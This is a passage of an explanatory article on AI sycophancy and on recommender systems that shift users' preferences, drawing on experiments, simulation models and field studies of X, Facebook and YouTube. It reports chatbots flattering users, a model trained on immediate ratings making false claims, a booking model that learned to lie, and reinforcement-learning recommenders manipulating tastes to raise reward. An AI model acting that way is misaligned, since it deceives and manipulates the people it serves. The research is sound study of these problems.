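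In two of the experiments, participants imagined themselves in a dispute of this kind and read a reply that either supported or criticised their actions. In the third, they described a real conflict from their own lives and discussed it with GPT-4o over eight exchanges. The researchers had instructed the model to treat the person's actions either as reasonable and justified or as unreasonable and unjustified. The table compares participants who got the supportive version with those who got the critical one.

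| | Participants | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute | 804 | +62% | −28% |
| Imagined dispute, with replies labelled as human or AI | 801 | +43% | −21% |
| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | +25% | −10% |

On the seven-point scales in the live chat, these differences were about 1 point for being in the right and half a point for making amends. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, about 75% of those who had read criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read support.

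People nevertheless rated the supportive replies 9 to 15% higher in quality. They also trusted the supportive model more, and in the live chat they were 13% more willing to use it again. Many described it as objective or fair. Labelling the replies as AI-written lowered people's trust in them but didn't reduce their influence.

Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments had no neutral condition. They had tried neutral replies, but participants often read them as approval. Participants got either approval or disapproval, and most people would rather hear approval, so the results don't show that they would prefer flattery to tactful advice that considers both sides. It is also unclear whether the supportive replies served people worse in the live chat. Reddit users had judged the person to be in the wrong in the imagined disputes, but the researchers had deliberately kept the real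 conflicts ambiguous, so nobody knew who was in the wrong, and some participants may have had nothing to apologise for.

A later experiment did include a neutral assistant. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying over time* (2026) describes a study that assigned 1,364 people to discuss personal matters with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging AI for three weeks, or to use no AI.

 

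In this three-week study, people normally preferred to take their problems to friends and family, but less strongly after talking to the sycophantic AI than after talking to the neutral one. The difference was small, 0.37 points on a seven-point scale. It seemed to arise because people felt the AI understood them, not because the AI made them more certain of their views.

Other evidence is more reassuring. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Schwardmann, 2026) tested AI advice on 1,500 participants across 30 kinds of decision. The AI was measurably sycophantic and gave more reasons for whatever a person was already inclined to do. On average, its advice still moved people away from their initial leanings, because the information in it generally outweighed the flattery. Most surveyed experts had predicted otherwise. Making the AI more sycophantic reduced this shift away from initial leanings.

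In both these results and those of Cheng and colleagues, more sycophancy left people more attached to their first view. Schwardmann's participants, unlike Cheng's, did not prefer greater sycophancy. This may be because the studies compared the sycophantic adviser with different alternatives. A person can be indifferent between a mildly and a strongly flattering adviser and still dislike one who tells them that they behaved badly. People may also want flattery more after a quarrel than when they are making an ordinary decision.

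### What OpenAI promised

After the rollback, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its launch process and treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch, even if the A/B tests looked good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, let some users try certain updates early, and announce even subtle changes. These measures address the decision to ignore the testers, the part of the failure OpenAI understands best.

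In its first account, OpenAI also promised to change how it uses feedback to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". It didn't say how it would measure this. Return visits, an obvious choice, could reward flattery. Participants in the live chat were more willing to return to the model that flattered them, and three weeks of flattery made an AI more attractive compared with friends and family. Measuring for longer helps only if people discover in that time that the advice was bad.

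Neither account gives the weight that thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings would have in future training. By July 2026, Schwardmann found that leading models were not becoming more sycophantic, though their sycophancy was still measurable. One would hope for this result if developers had started testing for sycophancy, but it is not evidence that they rely less on ratings.

### Rating after the consequences are known

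Liang and colleagues propose a more thorough change, asking for the rating after the person has seen what the advice led to. Waiting for real outcomes would be slow, and exposing people to bad ones could be unethical, so they simulate the outcomes with a language model. They call this *reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation*.

In the main test, a chatbot advises a simulated customer who can't see the products' features. After the customer decides whether to buy, the language model reveals whether the purchase meets the customer's requirement. A simulated evaluator compares two such conversations only after this step and chooses the better one. The chatbot is trained on these choices in the usual way. The simulation may be wrong about the product, but the chatbot can't improve its score by making the customer more hopeful, because what it tells the customer doesn't affect the simulated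 facts.

When the researchers trained a chatbot on immediate ratings, customers' satisfaction rose during training while their actual utility fell below zero. Training on hindsight ratings raised both. The researchers then had 200 people shop with a chatbot trained on either immediate or hindsight ratings. Participants rated the service before and after learning whether their purchase met the requirement, and buyers could return it.

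| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Actual utility (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

If an A/B test had asked for ratings at the end of the conversation, these chatbots would have scored almost the same, with the worse one slightly ahead.

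Shopping suits the method unusually well because the researchers gave each participant a clear requirement, and a single fact settled whether the purchase met it. The bad advice consisted largely of false statements, which are only one kind of sycophancy. On a standard sycophancy test, where lower is better, hindsight training improved the score only from 0.685 to 0.667. To apply the method to Daniel's quarrel, a developer would need to simulate how his sister would respond to an apology, and a language model that tends to side with the user might well predict that she would reconcile with him without one.

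Hindsight also shows only the consequences of what a person actually did. In the shopping study, people who bought nothing received no further information, so a customer whom the chatbot had talked out of a good television would never have known. The booking model exploited the same gap when it learned to discourage people from travelling. A simulation could fill the gap by showing the evaluator what would have happened if the customer had bought the television, if the developer thinks to include that outcome.

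## Simulated recommenders that change the tastes they learn

A rating given in hindsight corrects for what a person didn't know, but anyone using it still has to assume that her preferences haven't changed. People's tastes can change over years of using a feed, partly because of the feed itself. Nobody can observe real people's tastes directly, so much of the research uses simulated users, whose preferences researchers can read at every step.

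### How a slight interest becomes a strong one

Suppose a video app has only two topics, street fights and cooking. Daniel's interest in fights is 0.55, meaning that he would pick a fight clip over a cooking clip 55% of the time. The app gives 80% of the slots to whichever topic a user prefers, and each week the user's interest moves a tenth of the way towards the share shown:

new interest = old interest + 0.1 × (share shown − old interest)

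After one week, Daniel's interest is 0.55 + 0.1 × (0.8 − 0.55) = 0.575. His neighbour Emma starts at 0.45, so cooking leads for her and fights get only 20% of her slots. The last row shows how often the app is right if it predicts that each will pick their leading topic.

| | Start | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 10 | Week 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel's interest in fights | 0.55 | 0.575 | 0.5975 | 0.618 | 0.713 | 0.799 |
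| Emma's interest in fights | 0.45 | 0.425 | 0.4025 | 0.382 | 0.287 | 0.201 |
| Accuracy for both | 55% | 58% | 60% | 62% | 71% | 80% |

Daniel's interest tends to 0.8 and Emma's to 0.2. They start almost alike and end up far apart, while the app's predictions improve for both. The company could see the same improvement if Daniel had preferred fights four times out of five all along and the app had slowly found this out. Accuracy therefore can't show whether a system is learning tastes or creating them. To find out, the company would have to compare Daniel with similar people who got a different feed.

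Daniel's interest in fights shifts because the recommender exaggerates it. If fights got 55% of the slots, his interest would stay at 0.55. It would also shift, towards 0.5, under an even split, even though an even split sounds more neutral.

### What makes a feed amplify

Kalimeris, Bhagat and colleagues (2021), in *Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems*, prove a related result for matrix factorisation, a common form of collaborative filtering. Matrix factorisation describes each user and each item by a short list of numbers. To get an item's score s for a user, it multiplies the matching numbers in their two lists and adds the products. The system predicts that the user will like the item with probability σ(s) = 1/(1 + exp(−s)). It shows the item with a probability proportional to exp(βs), so it picks almost uniformly at random if β is close to zero and nearly always shows the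 top-scoring item if β is very large.

The central assumption is that people overshoot the system's predictions. They like high-scoring items a little more often than predicted, and low-scoring items a little less often:

chance of liking = σ(s) + γ × a × r(s), where r(s) = 2.33 × s × exp(−s²)

The number γ, between 0 and 1, measures how easily the user is influenced. The factor a is the smaller of σ(s) and 1 − σ(s), and it keeps the result between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.5, the formula gives:

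| Score | Predicted chance of liking | Actual chance of liking |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 38% | 21% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 62% | 79% |
| 2 | 88.1% | 88.6% |

If fight clips score 0.5 for Daniel, the system predicts that he will like 62% of them, but he likes 79%, so it raises their score. His liking rises with the score, so the next prediction is also too low. Kalimeris and colleagues prove that this process has no stable resting point, provided the items vary enough. The system stops updating only if every score is zero, and any departure from zero grows. If the items' features are also uncorrelated, every non-zero score moves further from zero at each step.

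In the simulations, recommendations narrowed faster with a high β, and the effects were stronger for users who were more easily influenced. Even when only one item in a thousand was problematic, the system showed such items more and more often to users who initially leaned towards them. Ordinary items that appealed to the same users helped lead to the problematic ones.

The proof depends heavily on its assumption about people. In the model, a user's taste is always the system's own prediction plus a push in the same direction, so users have no independent taste that could show a prediction to be wrong. They also never get bored the way Ariela did with her cat videos. The proof shows what happens if people always overshoot the prediction, but experiments would have to test whether they do.

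Kalimeris and colleagues simulated two remedies. Removing most of the problematic items from the whole system lowered their starting share, but the share shown to interested users still grew. Making the system learn more slowly worked better. One version cuts the learning rate over time, so that a reaction after 200 rounds has an eleventh of the effect of one at the start. This kept recommendations more varied, but it would also make the system slow to adapt when a devoted Bach listener became curious about jazz.

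They tried a simpler remedy on real users of Facebook, where three of the four authors worked. For people whose recommended videos had averaged more than 25% borderline nudity over a week, the system multiplied the scores of such videos by 0.1. Over the three-week experiment, with 37,000 people in each group, the treated group saw progressively less of this content than the control group, and its overall interaction with videos and other content rose by up to 2%. This suggests that Facebook had been showing these people more borderline nudity than was good even for engagement. But the researchers did not measure tastes, so the feed may have changed what people wanted or may only have misjudged it.

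### Side effects and incentives

Daniel's two-topic app shifted his taste as a side effect. It gave most of the slots to whatever he preferred that week, and its rule didn't reward changing his preferences. A system that plans ahead, however, can increase its reward by changing them. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) point out in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* that some preferences are easier to satisfy than others, perhaps because more content matches them or because people who hold them react more strongly.

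Suppose Daniel clicks on 60% of cooking clips and 50% of crash compilations. Every crash clip he sees raises his chance of clicking on the next one by 10 percentage points, up to 90%. The expected numbers of clicks are:

| Clips shown | All cooking | All crashes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 4 | 2.4 | 2.6 |
| 10 | 6.0 | 8.0 |

A system that maximises the next click shows Daniel cooking every time. One that maximises clicks over ten clips shows him crashes from the start, even though it gets slightly fewer clicks while his taste changes. Nobody has to program it to change his taste, because *reinforcement learning* trains a system on the total reward from a sequence of actions, and the system can learn to increase that total by changing what he likes.

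A recommender's influence on users' tastes is harder to remove when training rewards it than when it is a side effect. If a company blocks one profitable way of changing Daniel's tastes, training will favour another. Williams and colleagues found this pattern when they tried to stop their booking model from lying.

How far ahead real recommenders plan is only partly known. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a live video recommender with a reward horizon of 4 to 10 hours, a short time in which to change someone's tastes. The training change with the clearest effect nearly tripled how often the system nominated videos from outside the usual top ranks. According to the survey, the developers never isolated any gain from influencing users' later preferences.

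### Estimating and penalising a shift

Carroll and his co-authors propose that a company estimate how a new recommender would change its users before deploying it. Their method works as follows:

1. Train a model on records of what past recommenders offered people and what they chose. The model estimates each person's current preferences from their history, and training adjusts it until those estimates predict the person's next choice well.
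2. Let the new recommender make a simulated offer, have the model predict the choice, add that choice to the history and repeat. This produces a possible future for each user.
3. Simulate another future in which the user's preferences develop in a way the designers consider safe.
4. Take the items the user chose in the first future, and calculate how much less they would have been worth to the user with the safe preferences.

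If Daniel values a fight clip at 0.9 after using the new recommender and would otherwise have valued it at 0.4, each fight clip he watches adds 0.5 to the estimated shift. The first step assumes something about how preferences lead to choices. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that this kind of assumption can't be inferred from behaviour alone, however much of it is observed.

For the safe preferences, Carroll and colleagues use two baselines. One is the user's initial preferences. The other is the user's "natural" preferences, ideally those a person would develop with access to all content and the ability to take it in. Nobody can observe such a person, so the researchers substitute a recommender that picks items at random. They then train a new system on the sum of an item's value under the user's current, initial and natural preferences. For Daniel, the scores might be:

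| | Current | Initial | Natural | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fight clip | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 1.8 |
| Cooking clip | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 2.0 |

Engagement alone favours the fight clip, but the sum favours cooking.

The researchers tested this on simulated users who gradually adopted preferences that suited what they expected the feed to offer. Users with certain tastes chose more predictably, so a recommender could get more engagement from them. The table gives average totals over ten rounds for the case where the researchers could train and evaluate with the users' true preferences.

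| | Next click only | Long horizon | Long horizon with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value under current preferences (engagement) | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Value under initial preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Value under natural preferences | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |
| Sum | 9.69 | 6.33 | 16.05 |

The long-horizon system got the most engagement by pushing users towards one narrow range of tastes. Their choices had slightly negative value when judged by their initial preferences. The system that maximised the next click pushed users the same way, but less strongly. The penalty kept users much closer to both baselines, but engagement was 30% lower than with the long-horizon system. The paper describes this loss as slight, though a company might consider it significant.

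A company would have to estimate preferences from recorded choices. When the researchers did this for systems also trained on the estimated model, they estimated the unpenalised system's sum at 7.17, more than twice the true 3.36. The estimates still ranked the penalised system higher, so they may be more useful for comparing recommenders than for measuring harm. These results depend on the simulated users. Carroll and colleagues deliberately chose conditions in which a long-horizon system would manipulate, and real people's preferences change in more complicated ways.

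The method also treats whatever explains a person's momentary choices as their preferences. If Daniel was already hooked on fights when the company took its first measurement, the penalty would help protect that taste.

### Why "natural" is a value judgement

A random recommender also influences Daniel, so his tastes under it are not just a fact about him, as the word *natural* suggests. In the two-topic app, it would fill half his feed with fights and pull his interest towards 0.5. Without the app, his tastes might follow those of his workmates, who talk about fights, and end up at 0.7. If a new feed leaves him at 0.6, it has pushed him towards fights compared with the random feed and away from them compared with life without the app. The company could use data to measure each shift, but it couldn't use data alone to decide which comparison to use.

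The penalty also applies to every departure from the baseline, including harmless ones. A feed that taught Daniel to love cooking would be penalised just as if it had given him a new obsession with crashes. Carroll and colleagues accept that their method will penalise some harmless shifts, because they think trusting a short list of shifts is safer than trying to define all the bad ones.

People also have preferences about how their preferences change, which Franklin and colleagues call *preference-change preferences*. Daniel might be glad to have acquired a taste for cooking by learning to cook, but resent the same taste if subliminal images had caused it. The penalty measures only how much his tastes have changed, so it treats both cases alike.

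### Eight ways to serve someone who changes

If a person's preferences change, a designer has to decide which ones should count. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) study this with a model in which the person has a different reward function in each state of mind. They assume the designer knows all these functions and how the system's actions affect them, so the remaining difficulties can't come from missing data.

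In one of their examples, Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories, but seeing them once would turn him into a conspiracy theorist who wants more. Each viewing is worth −100 to the original Bob and +100 to the converted one. Suppose the system shows him conspiracy theories three times, and that doing nothing would be worth 0. The total is −300 by Bob's initial preferences, −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 by the preferences he has at each moment, and 300 by his final preferences. Only a system that maximizes the first total would leave him alone.

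Carroll and his co-authors point out that the same numbers also fit a story in which the influence looks good. Bob might be a boy who hates reading, whom one good book would turn into a reader. The mathematics is identical in both stories, so a designer can't use it to decide whether Bob's initial preferences or his later ones should count.

The other main example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, shows that judging by someone's initial preferences can also favour changing them. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it doesn't make him happy. If his assistant motivates him to become one, he will hate the life. An assistant that judges everything by his initial preferences will still push him to become a poet and keep him one, however miserable he is.

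The paper compares eight objectives:

| Objective | What the system maximises | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Value by the person's preferences at each moment | It pays to make the person easier to please |
| Final | Value by the preferences the person ends up with | It pays to win the person over by any means |
| Initial | Value by the preferences at the start | The person may get stuck with them, or, like Derek, suffer for them |
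| Natural shifts | Value by the preferences the person would have had without the system | The system can't help the person improve on these, and may still push Derek into poetry |
| Constrained real-time | Real-time value, if preferences develop just as they would have without the system | The system may be able to do almost nothing |
| Myopic | Value of the next step only | Clickbait may win, and the system is less capable |
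| Privileged | Value by one set of preferences that the designer considers correct | Somebody has to choose the set, and pursuing it may still change the person |
| Unambiguously desirable | An outcome at least as good as doing nothing by every set of preferences the person could come to have | Doing nothing may be the only option |

Carroll and colleagues match recommenders trained by reinforcement learning to the real-time objective, and Yudkowsky's extrapolated volition to the privileged one. The standard way to train a chat assistant is close to the final objective, because raters judge a response after it has had a chance to influence them. This is consistent with the flattering model that OpenAI had to withdraw, although flattery can also win a good rating without changing the rater's lasting tastes.

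Shortening the horizon seems a simpler way to limit influence, though it also leaves out harms that arrive later. A system that plans one step ahead can't carry out a plan that takes ten. Carroll and colleagues prove that, in a simple class of cases where the person can change only once and can't change back, a long enough horizon makes influence the best policy under the real-time objective, provided the changed person yields a sufficiently higher average reward than the unchanged one. But a short horizon can also favor clickbait, which gets a click now and makes people trust the feed less next month. Avoiding clickbait was one reason YouTube explored longer horizons.

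### Why forbidding all change is also lock-in

A designer alarmed by Bob's case might forbid the system to change anyone's preferences. If this means judging everything by initial preferences, the outcome depends heavily on when the company first measures them. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist by then, the system will keep recommending conspiracy theories, and if he loses interest for some other reason, it will draw him back in. Carroll and colleagues call this *reward lock-in*. Asking him again every few months what he wants may not help, because the system has kept his preferences the same.

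The problem is worse when a service is meant to help someone change. A man who starts using a therapy chatbot may endorse the habits of thought that make him miserable. If the chatbot learns his preferences on the first day and keeps acting on them, it will encourage those habits even after he has begun to doubt them.

A rule that forbids only the system's own influence is more lenient. If a friend gets Daniel into guitar music, the feed may recommend more of it. But the rule would also stop a language tutor from interesting a student in Italian novels, and a therapist's chatbot from helping a patient to want different things. Applying it also requires some idea of what would happen without the system, which is hard to specify for an app that someone has used since childhood.

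The last objective in the table is more promising because it allows changes that every version of the person would welcome. A feed could teach Daniel to cook if neither the present Daniel nor any future Daniel it might produce would prefer that it had done nothing. But this also lets every possible version of Daniel veto a change, including a fanatic the feed could turn him into. In Bob's case, the only option left is to do nothing. If a designer ignores the fanatic's veto, as most people would, she is again judging which preferences are legitimate.

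Carroll and colleagues are still cautiously optimistic. People often help friends through changes of mind without a theory of whether to serve their earlier or later preferences, and an assistant might likewise make acceptable compromises without finding the best one. A natural first step is to ask people which changes they would welcome. The paper's model can't represent these wishes directly because its reward functions assign value to actions and outcomes, but not to changes in preferences.

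### What experiments with people add

A simulation can show that a loop would run under certain assumptions, but confirming those assumptions takes evidence from real users. The clearest recent evidence of a lasting loop comes from a campaign meant to get people to put down their phones. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) analyses 200,000 users from a week-long randomised experiment that a large Chinese short-video platform ran in 2022. Twenty-eight celebrities had recorded short videos telling viewers it was late and time to sleep. Between 1 and 5 a.m., the platform raised these videos' scores for each user in the treatment group until one had appeared in that user's feed.

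During the week, 18.5% of the treatment group received a reminder, compared with 2.3% of the control group. Late-night use in the treatment group rose by 14.75% and total use by 2.18%. Engagement remained higher for several weeks after the campaign.

Luo and colleagues' explanation is that the recommender had been showing some users too little celebrity content to learn that they liked it, much as Daniel's app never learned whether he would enjoy guitar lessons. Through the reminders, the recommender learned of this interest and responded with more of the same kind of entertainment. On this account, the users' tastes stayed the same, and the campaign corrected the system's locked-in estimate of them.

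This result supports the simulations' account of how a small change in exposure produces new feedback and a lasting change in the feed. It is weaker evidence that tastes change, because the experiment recorded only behaviour, and a new liking for celebrities would produce much the same behaviour as an old one that the platform had not detected. Even if the platform had discovered an existing taste, the result was not necessarily good for these users, who were watching more videos in the middle of the night.

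*Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* gives the simulations more direct support. It reports an experiment with hundreds of participants whose activity continually updated the rankings they saw.

 That paper, from 2025, reports that extremism and polarisation grew when the rankings rewarded engagement and matched content to the user.

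Other evidence suggests that people are harder to influence than the models assume. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, ran four experiments with nearly 9,000 participants on a site that imitated YouTube. More partisan recommendations had no detectable polarising effect on attitudes. However, participants watched for only 23 minutes on average, according to the University of Pennsylvania's *Naturalistic experiments on YouTube*. If a round of Daniel's loop takes a week, an experiment that short could not detect the shift. Political attitudes may also change more slowly than a taste for one kind of clip. The result is evidence against rapid conversions like Bob's, but provides little evidence about drift over months.

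People also don't follow recommendations blindly. *The Amplification Paradox in Recommender Systems* (Horta Ribeiro, Veselovsky and West, 2023) discusses conflicting evidence on this. Automated accounts that accept every recommendation end up with increasingly partisan or false content, but records of real users suggest that people mostly reach extreme content by other routes, such as links from other websites. A simulated user who accepts every recommendation can therefore make a recommender look more powerful than it is.

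Some newer models let users push back. In *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (2025), a passive user's opinion settles at

η × innate opinion + (1 − η) × recommended opinion

where η is the weight of the innate opinion. With an innate opinion of 0.3, a recommended one of 0.9 and η = 0.6, the user ends up at 0.54. A user who gradually cuts back on the platform returns to 0.3, but eventually gets nothing from the platform either. A third strategy is to keep using it and cut back whenever the drift becomes too large. This requires users to notice that they are drifting, which is difficult if each week's change is as small as Daniel's.

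Real feeds may not narrow what each person consumes. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026) describes conflicting findings. In some studies, recommenders lead individuals to explore more while concentrating overall demand on the same items. Researchers have to change a feed and check which effects persist to find out whether it has lastingly changed someone, as a field experiment on X has done for political attitudes.

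## Switching X's feed algorithm on and off

In the summer of 2023, nearly 5,000 American users of X let researchers choose their feed for about seven weeks. The researchers assigned half to For You, which X's algorithm ranks, and half to Following, which was then chronological. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports that switching the algorithm on moved people's political opinions to the right, but switching it off didn't move them back.

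### Two experiments in one

Before the study, 76% of the participants used X's default algorithmic feed, and 24% had chosen the chronological one. The researchers assigned everyone to a feed at random, so about half of each group had to switch. Comparing switchers with stayers within each group shows the effect of turning the algorithm on for the 1,206 people who started on the chronological feed, and of turning it off for the 3,759 who started on the algorithmic one.

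The polling company YouGov recruited the participants, who all used X at least several times a month, and surveyed them before and after. X had no part in the study. About 85% of participants said they had kept to their assigned feed always or most of the time. Among those who installed a browser extension, 89% were on their assigned feed. The researchers compared people by assigned feed, whether or not they used it, because people who ignore instructions may differ from those who follow them. Estimates for the people who complied were very similar.

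About 22% of participants dropped out before the second survey, including 22.7% of those who had to switch and 20.9% of those who didn't. If the switchers who left had been unusually liberal, the remaining switchers would have looked more conservative without anyone changing their mind. Gauthier and colleagues calculated how much this could have distorted the results and concluded that it made no meaningful difference.

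### What changed and what didn't

The table gives the effects in standard deviations, with 95% intervals for the significant ones. None of the effects of switching off is significant.

| | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | 0.14 (0.03 to 0.25) | −0.06 |
| Conservative policy priorities | 0.11 (0.02 to 0.20) | 0.04 |
| Belief that investigating Trump was unacceptable | 0.08 (0.01 to 0.16) | 0.00 |
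| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | 0.12 (0.03 to 0.21) | 0.01 |
| All opinions on policy and news combined | 0.12 (0.04 to 0.21) | 0.02 |
| Partisanship and hostility between parties | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Low wellbeing | 0.03 | 0.01 |

The effects are small, and some of the intervals nearly reach zero. The combined measure is the most convincing because it doesn't depend on picking the questions that happened to show an effect.

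One significant effect and one non-significant effect may still be the same size, so the asymmetry needs its own test. If switching off exactly reversed switching on, the two effects on the combined measure would add up to zero. They add up to 0.14, with a 95% interval of 0.05 to 0.24 by a rough calculation from the published figures, so the asymmetry is unlikely to be due to chance.

Seven weeks of the algorithm did not change which party people supported or how they felt about the other side. These attitudes may be too settled to change that quickly, though Gauthier and colleagues cite an experiment that did change feelings about the other side by moving hostile posts up or down the feed. The shift in opinions seems to have come from Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views hardly changed, but the sample was too small to compare the groups reliably.

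### From a post to a follow

The researchers attribute the asymmetry to the accounts people follow while the algorithm is on. It shows people posts by political activists they don't follow, some people then follow those activists, and they keep seeing the activists' posts after the algorithm is switched off. Suppose Daniel has always used the chronological feed and tries For You for the summer. It shows him posts by a campaigner against immigration, whom he finds persuasive and follows. When he returns to the chronological feed in September, he still sees the campaigner's posts.

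The evidence for the first step is strong. The browser extension saved the first 100 posts in each participant's algorithmic and chronological feeds. Activists wrote 27% of the posts in the algorithmic feeds and 21% of those in the chronological ones. News outlets wrote 11% of the posts in the algorithmic feeds and 27% in the chronological ones. The algorithm showed more conservative posts to all participants, including Democrats.

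Evidence for the second step is thinner. Only 2,387 participants let the researchers see which accounts they followed, and 556 of them had started on the chronological feed. Among those 556, 11.7% of those told to switch to the algorithm followed at least one conservative account afterwards, compared with 8.0% of the others. That difference of 3.7 percentage points (0.5 to 7.0) amounts to about ten people. For following activists of any leaning, the difference was 2.3 points, with an interval that includes zero (−0.1 to 4.8). A regression that adjusts for people's backgrounds gives somewhat clearer results, at 0.13 standard deviations for all activists (0.01 to 0.25) and 0.18 for conservative ones (0.05 to 0.32).

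Exposure alone can't explain who gained followers. The algorithm increased liberal activists' share of posts by 3.1 percentage points and conservative activists' share by 2.8, yet only the conservative activists gained followers. Participants' existing preferences must have mattered too, or perhaps the particular activists did.

The study did not test the third step directly, because nobody switched from the chronological feed to the algorithm and back. But the extension recorded what people's chronological feeds would have shown at the end of the study. The share of posts by conservative accounts in these feeds was 9.0 percentage points higher (2.6 to 15.5) for people who had switched to the algorithm than for those who had stayed on the chronological one. The accounts that switchers had newly followed would therefore have affected what they saw after switching back, but this doesn't show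 that their opinions would have lasted.

Two press releases claim more than the paper does. Nature Asia's *X's algorithm may influence political attitudes* (2026) describes the effects as persisting after people return to a chronological feed, which the experiment never tested. University of St. Gallen's *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA* (2026) attributes the asymmetry to the follows, whereas the paper claims only that they *help* explain it. The more modest claim is right, especially since the researchers hadn't expected such one-directional effects, as Philine Widmer, one of the four, told PsyPost for *X's feed algorithm shifts users' political opinions to the right* (2026).

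### Four groups of users

The results for all four groups fit the idea that the algorithm leaves a lasting mark:

| | Stayed chronological | Switched on | Stayed algorithmic | Switched off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Republican issues among their priorities | 38% | 43% | 43% | 44% |
| Trump investigations unacceptable | 20% | 25% | 23% | 22% |
| No positive view of President Zelensky | 33% | 41% | 41% | 40% |
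| Follow a conservative account | 8% | 12% | 10% | 10% |

The people who stayed on the chronological feed held different opinions from the other three groups. After seven weeks on the algorithmic feed, people who had switched to it held much the same opinions as people who had used it all along. People who had switched from the algorithmic feed to the chronological one still held those opinions.

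However, participants had chosen their original feeds themselves. Those who started on the chronological feed were a little older, more often white and college-educated, and more likely to use X for hard news. The asymmetry remained when Gauthier and colleagues reweighted the data to make the two groups alike in these respects, but they acknowledge that the groups may differ in ways they didn't measure. For example, someone who changes a default setting may like to be in control and may react differently to the same posts.

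Many of the chronological users had probably used the algorithm before, because it was the default. If exposure has a lasting effect, it is unclear why it hadn't already affected them. They may have switched away quickly, or the ranking may have changed since, as Elon Musk had bought the company only the previous autumn. The effect may also wear off. The researchers could have learned more by asking people when they had last used For You.

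### Why switching off can't settle the matter

Before this experiment, the best-known evidence came from Facebook and Instagram. In *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) moved consenting users to chronological feeds during the 2020 American election. These users spent substantially less time on the platforms. They saw more political and untrustworthy content on both, and less uncivil content on Facebook. But their political knowledge, polarisation and other key attitudes didn't change significantly over three months.

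The algorithms could still have affected those attitudes, because the participants had been using the algorithms before the experiment began. Suppose Daniel's chronological feed used to contain 2 posts a day from activists. For You shows him 10, and he follows enough of their authors that his chronological feed now contains 9.

| Daniel's history | Activist posts per day |
|---|---|
| Never used the algorithm | 2 |
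| Uses it now | 10 |
| Used it and switched it off | 9 |

The algorithm's full effect is 10 − 2 = 8 posts a day. It splits into two parts:

(10 − 9) + (9 − 2) = 1 + 7

A switch-off experiment measures only the first part. The second part is the effect that remains after the algorithm is switched off, and everyone in the experiment has it, whichever feed they get. If Daniel's opinions depend on how many activist posts he reads, they will hardly change when he switches feeds, even though the algorithm has already changed them a great deal. They would also hardly change if the algorithm had never influenced him, so the null result is consistent with both possibilities.

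The results from X therefore don't contradict those from Facebook and Instagram. Switching the algorithm off had no detectable effect on political attitudes in either study, and only Gauthier and colleagues also tested switching it on. This doesn't show that Meta's algorithms had already changed users' attitudes, because the studies covered different platforms at different times, and people may use X more for politics.

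According to *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Facebook made temporary emergency changes to its ranking around the election to reduce the spread of false claims about voter fraud. These changes reduced misinformation in the control group's feeds, so the Facebook experiment compared the chronological feed with a temporarily altered algorithm. This mostly affects the findings about misinformation, but it also makes the null result on attitudes a less reliable guide to ordinary times.

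Experiments in which people leave a platform fit the idea of a lasting effect somewhat better, because leaving also removes the accounts they follow. Gauthier and colleagues cite one in which quitting Facebook in 2018 reduced political polarisation. In another, from 2020, quitting Facebook and Instagram reduced reported votes for Trump, but the effect fell short of the threshold the researchers had set in advance. Leaving also removes friends, arguments and an hour or so of scrolling, so these experiments can't isolate the effect of losing the followed accounts.

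A better test would keep randomly chosen newcomers off the algorithm for years. Twitter once had a similar group. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (2021) describes a long-running experiment in which a control group with nearly two million daily active accounts had a chronological feed. The study found that the ranking amplified the mainstream right more than the mainstream left in six of seven countries, but it didn't measure whether the ranking changed users' opinions. A shorter test would put chronological users on the algorithm for seven weeks, return a random half to their old feed, and survey everyone again months later.

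### Robots that watch YouTube

Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023) attribute most of what YouTube users watch to the users' own preferences. In *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, they took the viewing histories of 125 people, most of whom had watched a good deal of far-right content. For each person, four automated accounts watched the same 60 videos, so that YouTube would treat them alike. One account then watched the next 60 videos in that person's history. The others followed simple rules, such as always playing the top recommendation.

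The accounts that followed the recommendations watched videos that were less partisan than those the real people had watched, especially when the person had watched a lot of far-right content. Subscribing to the person's three favourite channels made little difference. This evidence suggests that YouTube's recommendations, if anything, steered its most partisan viewers towards the centre.

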